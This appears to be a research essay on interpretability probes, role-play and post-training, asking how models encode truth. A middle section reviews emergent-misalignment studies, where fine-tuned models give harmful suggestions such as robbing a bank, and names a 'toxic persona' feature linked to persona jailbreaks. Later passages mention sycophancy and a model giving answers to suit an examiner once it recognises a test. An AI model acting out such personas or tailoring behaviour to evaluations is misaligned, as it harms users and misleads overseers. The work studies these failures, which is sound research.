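Sturgeon and colleagues found that probes usually still classify a character's false beliefs as false during role-play, while Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play can cause probes to classify false answers as true. The studies differ in where they read the probe, how they induced the role and which questions they asked, and each difference could explain part of the conflict.

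Sturgeon and colleagues read the probe at the end of a user's statement, where the model only has to take in what someone else has said. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's own answer, where the state may also represent whether the answer suits the current speaker. Laubrock's experiments showed that later positions can change while the states at the text itself stay much the same. But position can't fully explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

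The two studies also differed in how openly the role was a pretence. A prompt that tells an AI system to be Charles Darwin obviously asks for a performance, whereas the model in the chakra conversation appears to have arrived at its position through its own replies over many turns. The weak effect of the stories and the ease with which Smith and colleagues got Gemini to drop a fictional role both suggest that this difference matters.

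The questions differed too. Lampinen and colleagues saw a reversal only on questions about the subject under discussion. Sturgeon and colleagues tested statements from across a character's field and era, most of which had not come up before the test. Many of these statements were more like the general science questions, whose margins also stayed positive in the chakra conversation.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A margin compares two answers to the same question, so it can change sign even if both scores fall. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly report where claims lie on a fixed scale. When they compared falsehoods the character believes with ones it rejects, they too found a relative shift towards the character's view, though a much smaller one.

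The truth direction may also depend on what the model has just read. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the directions that separate true from false answers when the prompt does and doesn't include a relevant passage. The two directions were most alike in the middle layers but never the same, and they differed more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. A probe fitted to neutral prompts might therefore misclassify claims that have been disputed in the conversation, even if it still classifies other claims correctly.

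Researchers could settle the matter by testing one model on one set of claims after inducing the same role in three separate ways: by prompt, by training, and by a long conversation that argues for half of the claims and never mentions the others. They would fit a new probe in each context and read it both at the end of each statement and at the model's answer. A reversal only at the answer would mean that the conversation had changed the readout, while a reversal at the statement as well would mean that the encoding itself depends on the role. Patching in states from a neutral conversation would show which of the two positions controls what the model says.

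### A feature for a toxic character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the characters themselves inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o to give bad answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each model misbehaved well outside its field. One trained on bad car advice, for instance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Models trained on good advice in the same fields did not misbehave in this way.

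To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a crosscoder but describes the states of one model at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's internal states on pretraining text and got 2.1 million features. They then ran the original model and the misaligned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.

A feature can become more active without affecting the model's behavior, so the researchers also steered with the top 1,000. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when added to its states and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted. Ten features stood out, and the researchers interpreted each one by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly.

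The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural tests found no misalignment until the share was at least 25%.

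The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 200 examples of secure code suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of good answers about health left only 0.5% of responses misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original level. We would expect quick recovery if the helpful Assistant were still available and only needed to become more probable again. But as with other retraining experiments, the recovery doesn't show what the misaligned model represented as true beforehand.

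A model can play a harmful character without getting facts wrong. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts. Steering with a feature for sarcasm produced factual errors, but a sarcastic speaker says false things without believing them. If either kind of steering caused a model to say that knuckle-cracking leads to arthritis, the answer alone would be poor evidence of what the model believed.

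This makes the probe results for emergent misalignment more surprising. The medical advice in the training data had nothing to do with history, but denials of atrocities moved towards "true" on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues found the same shift in a smaller Qwen model trained on insecure code, although only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned.

The reversals in Gemma suggest that, if the training makes a malicious character the default, the probe may be picking up how claims look from that character's point of view. In that case, asking the trained model to answer as an honest historian should restore the old scores. If the scores stayed high, the training would have changed the encoding for every character.

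### Where the characters come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and looked for their origins in web text. In Gemma 3, one feature responded to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Steering with features chosen at random from the same shortlist had almost no effect.

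The bad training also weakened features connected with being an assistant. In Llama 3.1, re-strengthening one of these features reduced misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. Training therefore moved the model away from the assistant character as well as towards another, as the formula for updating characters predicts.

The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages from an open collection. The pages that activated the harmful features most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. These results show what the features respond to, but not that such pages created them.

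The researchers then tested whether such pages could cause misalignment. Training on the pages themselves did not reliably misalign the models, even after the researchers cleaned the pages and matched each with a suitable question. The models mostly became incoherent. But when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, and Gemma 3 was trained on them, up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with about 4% when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages.

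Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. The persona selection model offers an explanation for the difference between the datasets. A well-informed assistant might well reply with a page about a villain, so that reply is weak evidence about the assistant's own character. Villainous advice is much stronger evidence. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or the style of AI-written text.

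On this evidence, emergent misalignment is both a reweighting and a persona shift. It is a reweighting because the bad training made the toxic persona feature, which already existed, more active and so gave it more influence over the answer. The feature represents a kind of character, so the model also answers as that character more often, which is a persona shift.

However, the method favours this conclusion. Wang and colleagues built their list of features from pretraining text, so it could hardly include a feature that the bad training created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can show only which existing features became stronger or weaker, and suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones. The truth direction also turned much further in emergent misalignment than in persona fine-tuning, so the training may have done more than strengthen a character the model already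 had.

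## Which experimental results could decide between the accounts

Nearly every result so far is consistent with more than one of the five internal changes. A probe that gives the same reading before and after post-training counts against a change of encoding but is compatible with the other four. Researchers can learn more by running several tests on the same model and claims, choosing tests whose results would differ depending on which change occurred.

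### Six tests and what each change predicts

In the toy model, the base model endorses the knuckle myth 73% of the time, or 90% when it writes as the neighbour who trusts folk wisdom. After post-training, the assistant endorses it 12% of the time. The table shows the result each change would produce in six tests, and its last column lists the changes that would produce the same result. In the steering test, a researcher raises the evidence t by 2 and measures the rise in the log-odds of endorsing the myth, which is 2 in the base model.

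| Test | Encoding change | Reweighting | Persona shift | Readout switch | Wrapper | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | Further towards false | No change | No change | No change | No change | All except encoding |
| Myth rate without the chat format | 12% | 12% or 73% | 73% | 12% or 73% | 73% | Persona and wrapper |
| Myth rate as the neighbour, in chat | 31% | 31% | 90% | 12% | 31% | Encoding, reweighting and wrapper |
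| Reasoning follows the new claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the assistant | If it uses the new source | No | Encoding, reweighting and persona |
| Positions whose states carry the change | The statement | After the statement | Where the prompt sets the character | Where the new source is | The last one, in late layers | Often reweighting and readout |
| Rise in log-odds when steering | 2 | 5 | 5.2 | 0 | 2 | Encoding and wrapper; nearly, reweighting and persona |

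The probe is the only test that distinguishes a change of encoding from all the other accounts, so its design matters. Laubrock found such a change in OLMo 2 using swaps, but his probes of negated statements missed it because he read them at the last position of the prompt and fitted a new one for each version of the model. A better test fits one probe to the base model and applies it at the statement in both versions. A second probe, fitted to the assistant, then tests whether the truth direction has turned.

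Asking the question in plain text, without the chat format, distinguishes the encoding change from the persona shift and the wrapper. This test is less useful for identifying the other two changes, because new weights or a new source may or may not depend on the chat format. If the old answer returns, an encoding change is still possible, because the encoding itself may depend on the format.

In chat, only a pure persona shift leaves the neighbour's answers at 90%. Three of the other changes lower them to 31%. Repeating the test in plain text separates the wrapper from the other two, because the wrapper disappears without the chat format and the neighbour's answers return to 90%.

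A wrapper that corrects direct verdicts would not change a calculation that uses the myth only as a premise. The reasoning test therefore needs tasks that never ask about the myth, such as estimating how many pianists develop arthritis. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, since a model's actions can contradict its statements. For example, researchers could have a model write a program that selects patients for arthritis screening, then check whether the program uses knuckle-cracking as a criterion.

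### Swapping and steering in more detail

Swaps of stored states between the original and trained models have to run in both directions. The two directions agreed for most of the behaviours that Loos and Eberle tested. In Llama, however, the trained model's states were enough to make the original model reason step by step, but the trained model still did so without them. In Qwen models, the trained model needed its own states to give harmful advice, but those states (excluding the ones for the last token of the prompt) were not enough to make the original model give it. In both cases, a swap in one direction would have given the wrong impression.

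A swap can also damage a model. On one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, turning sentences into structured commands, swapping in the original model's states made the trained models fall into repetitive loops in 17% to 41% of replies. A researcher who counted only correct replies might mistake this damage for evidence that the skill had been stored in the swapped states.

An encoding change is particularly hard to distinguish from a reweighting using swaps, because both affect the states after the statement. Laubrock notes that exchanging the statement's states at every layer up to a given depth at once would show how much of the change comes through the statement, but he did not run this experiment.

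Steering can help here because it measures how strongly the answer depends on the evidence. In the reweighted toy model, the weight on t has risen from 1 to 2.5, so raising t by 2 adds 5 to the log-odds. After a complete readout switch, the answer no longer depends on t, so steering t doesn't change the answer unless it also alters the new source.

A persona shift and a reweighting give similar results in this test. If the doctor gives the evidence a weight of 2.7 and the neighbour gives it a weight of 1, the assistant's log-odds rise by 5.2, because the assistant now nearly always answers as the doctor. Researchers can distinguish the two by steering the model while it writes as the neighbour. The log-odds then rise by 2 if post-training changed only which character the assistant plays, and by 5 if the new weights apply to every character.

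A larger steering effect might also mean only that the assistant gives more extreme answers in general. Doubling the weights on both truth and popularity would double the effect of steering without making truth more important relative to popularity. In Laubrock's authorship experiments, log-odds for texts of the same class varied more in the post-trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models. Researchers should therefore divide the effect by this spread, or also steer along a popularity direction and compare the two effects.

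The position at which the model is steered also matters. Laubrock steered at the last position, where the model forms its answer, and the effect correlated strongly (0.91 across 25 comparisons) with the difference the model's answers already showed between the two classes. He therefore treats the result as a consistency check. Steering at the statement would be a more independent test.

### Weighing three results together

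Suppose a study of the knuckle claim finds that the probe's output for the statement has not changed, the old answer does not return in plain text, and the assistant's reasoning follows the new claim. The next table gives an invented probability for each result under each change. None is 0 or 1, because probes miss things and models behave erratically.

If the five changes are equally likely before the tests and the tests are independent, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each change after the tests is the product of the numbers in its row divided by 1.133, the sum of the five products.

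| Change | Probe unchanged | Old answer not restored | Reasoning follows | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding change | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 7% |
| Reweighting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.441 | 39% |
| Persona shift | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.224 | 20% |
| Readout switch | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.378 | 33% |
| Wrapper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1% |

These results nearly exclude the wrapper account, but they don't support the rewiring account. The probability of the encoding change has fallen from 20% to 7%, and the three changes that fit neither account now have a combined probability of 92%. Someone who considered only the two original accounts would divide 0.081 by 0.090 and conclude from the same evidence that rewiring was 90% likely, but only because they had left out the other three options.

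The conclusion about rewiring depends heavily on the probe. If the probe misses half of all encoding changes, the first number in the table becomes 0.5, and the encoding change ends at 28%, just below reweighting at 30%, while the wrapper stays below 1%.

The assumption that the tests are independent is also doubtful. A change that survives in plain text is probably general enough to affect reasoning too, so the third result may add little to the second. Without the third result, the wrapper would still have a probability of 5%, the same as the encoding change.

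A researcher can also use the calculation to choose the next test. Reweighting and the readout switch still have similar probabilities, and steering at the statement should separate them. Suppose steering affects the assistant more than the base model, even after correcting for the spread of the answers. If the probability of this result is 0.2 under an encoding change, 0.7 under a reweighting, 0.5 under a persona shift, 0.1 under a readout switch and 0.2 under a wrapper, then the probability of reweighting rises to 65% and that of the readout switch falls to 8%.

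All of this treats the five changes as alternatives, although training can combine them. The percentages make most sense as answers to which change had the largest effect.

### Results that decide little by themselves

People often cite three findings in this debate that can't settle it alone.

- Little training was needed: a small update can act on an early layer and change how the network encodes many claims.
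- The truth directions are similar, as Du and colleagues found: two versions of a model can share a direction and still place the same claim on opposite sides of it.
- The change is quick to reverse: a short round of retraining might undo any of the five changes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be for an adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose a cutoff.

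Models with similar internals can behave very differently. Pandey compared Mistral with Zephyr, a version of it with further preference training. In both models, the attention heads that mattered for sycophancy were largely the same ones that mattered for judging statements, and the two rankings of heads had correlations of 0.846 and 0.848. But Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral.

### A study that could decide

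A study needs a model with published training data and checkpoints from each stage of training, such as OLMo 2. Researchers could count how often a claim and its denial occur in the pretraining text, search the post-training dialogues for corrections, and test the base model and each later checkpoint.

The questions should vary truth and popularity separately. For each popular myth, they would cover an unpopular falsehood, a popular truth and an unpopular truth on the same subject. Sturgeon and colleagues used a similar design for their characters' beliefs. The answers on unpopular truths would help to distinguish a reweighting from a change of encoding.

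The set would have to be large. OLMo 2 gained only seven percentage points on TruthfulQA, and at that rate 2,000 myths would yield a net gain of about 140 correct answers. The set should also include questions of intermediate difficulty for the models. A swap can't raise a perfect score, and small disturbances can reorder answers that are close to guessing. Laubrock notes that his study lacks a control of this kind. He would have liked to test his hybrids on a near-chance judgment that post-training had not changed.

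Every question should be asked in several wordings. In Laubrock's experiments, putting the question before the text changed the measured effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, compared with a typical effect of 0.43. Of the six declines that survived his correction for multiple tests, three did not hold with another wording. He also chose which comparisons to count as one family of tests after seeing the results, though five of the six declines survived a stricter correction across all the comparisons. A new study should fix its list of comparisons beforehand.

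The reasoning tasks should resemble ordinary requests, because a model that recognises a test may give the answers the examiner seems to want. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in a well-known honesty benchmark, it often named an AI safety researcher.

### Sham training and known changes

Comparing published checkpoints can show what changed, but not which part of the training caused it, so the study should also train new copies of the base model. One group of copies would learn from ordinary conversations plus corrections of a randomly chosen half of the myths. If their answers about the other half also improved, the training must have changed something more general than the individual claims it corrected.

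A second group would receive sham training on the same prompts and replies, but with the correct and incorrect labels shuffled, as in Pandey's control run. Pandey also took the training and probe questions from different parts of the trivia collection, so that the probe results could not reflect memorised answers.

Laubrock's training experiment shows why a sham group, trained with random labels, is necessary. He fitted probes to the last position of the base model and tested them on the trained models, and vice versa, to measure how much accuracy they lost in the upper layers. On newspaper texts, the average loss in d′ was 2.09 after training with correct labels, 0.86 with random labels and 0.22 with conversations alone. Training with random labels reorganised the last position considerably but barely improved the answers. Without that group, he might have attributed the whole loss of 2.09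 to the model learning about authorship.

Models trained on conversations alone would be a poor substitute for the sham group. In Laubrock's experiment, they put only 65% to 76% of their probability on the two permitted answers, while models trained with labels put nearly all of it there. The random-label models also varied widely between runs in how likely they were to answer "AI", so each kind of training needs several runs.

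A third group would contain models with known changes. Researchers could make a wrapper by training only the final matrix, a persona shift by using a system prompt, and a reweighting by amplifying existing attention heads. Training on synthetic documents that state the correction could change the encoding, although Smith and colleagues warn that researchers must still check whether an implanted belief has taken hold. Running all six tests on these models would show how often each test gives each result, and those frequencies could replace the invented probabilities in the worked example.

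### Deciding in advance what counts as no change

Several of the predictions are that something stays the same. Finding no significant difference in a statistical test can't establish this, because a small or noisy study will usually find none even when a real one exists. Researchers need to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they will treat as no change, before they see the data.

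Suppose researchers scale the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1, and they treat a change of less than 0.10 in either direction as negligible. If the average score for myths rises by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08, they can report no meaningful change because the whole interval is within that margin. If the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.19, the result is inconclusive, even though the average change is the same.

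In Pandey's preference training, the measured changes in AUROC stayed within the margin of 0.05, and the confidence intervals for the separate conditions overlapped. Overlap is a weaker standard than requiring the confidence interval for the difference to fit inside the margin. For one of Pandey's models, an AUROC of 0.83 had an interval from 0.77 to 0.89, which is wider than the margin. Comparing two versions of a model on the same statements can be more precise, but the study would have to report the interval for the difference.

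The margin should also be based on the model's behaviour. Researchers could steer the base model's states at the statement by various amounts and set it at the largest shift that changes the model's answers by less than, say, two percentage points. A probe shift smaller than that could not explain much of a correction from 73% to 12%.

Swaps also need margins, and enough questions to make those margins usable. Using 100 pairs of statements, Laubrock estimated that the statement's states transferred 45% of the correction in Gemma 3 12B, with an interval from 28% to 77%. We can tell from this range that the statement mattered, but not whether it carried most of the change.

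### What the results would favour

The rewiring account would gain the most support if the base model's probe moved towards "false" for the corrected myths by more than both the margin and the shift after sham training. Replacing the base model's states at the statement with the assistant's should then make the base model reject those myths and give better advice, and the reverse swap should bring the myths back in the assistant. Both effects should also appear in plain text.

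The output-wrapper account predicts the opposite pattern. The probe's results would stay within the margin, the model would give the old answer again in plain text, and the assistant would still rely on the myth in its estimates and programs. Steering should work as well as before, and the correction should appear only at the last position in the late layers.

If the probe stayed within the margin but the assistant reasoned from the correction, the evidence would favour one of the changes in between. A stronger response to steering, together with better answers on unpopular truths and on myths left out of training, would point to reweighting. If the neighbour endorsed the myth as often as before and steering affected its answers as much as before, a persona shift would be more likely. With a readout switch, the answer would depend on states elsewhere in the prompt instead of the evidence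 at the statement.

The study should cover more than one size of model. Pandey estimated which answer each layer favoured, and compared prompts where a model resisted a user's error with those where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked about three-quarters of the way through the network and shrank by more than half before the output, as one would expect if late layers override an earlier judgment. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the difference peaked at the output. A small model might therefore show a late override that a larger one lacks.

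### What better data cannot settle

A study like this could establish which positions and layers carry a correction, how much the correction depends on the format or the character, and how strongly the answer follows the evidence. Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted these measurements.

Some of the questions concern what a belief is. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. This person might believe that the card is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or just on some flat surface. Several descriptions predict the same behaviour, and there may be no deeper fact about which one is right. An assistant's belief could likewise be that knuckle-cracking is harmless, that it doesn't cause arthritis, or that doctors consider it safe. Asking the assistant more questions would distinguish between some of these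 descriptions, but probably not all.

Smith and colleagues also discuss a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may have no internal feature for such attacks, because its search through possible moves can produce each one separately. An assistant might likewise give consistent advice about knuckles without having an internal feature for it, and whether that counts as a belief would still depend on one's theory of belief.

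Other disagreements are about the level of description. Even with measurements at every layer, researchers would have to choose where the encoding begins, which determines whether some changes count as a new encoding or a reweighting. They would also have to choose how much of a correction the statement's states must carry before the encoding counts as changed.
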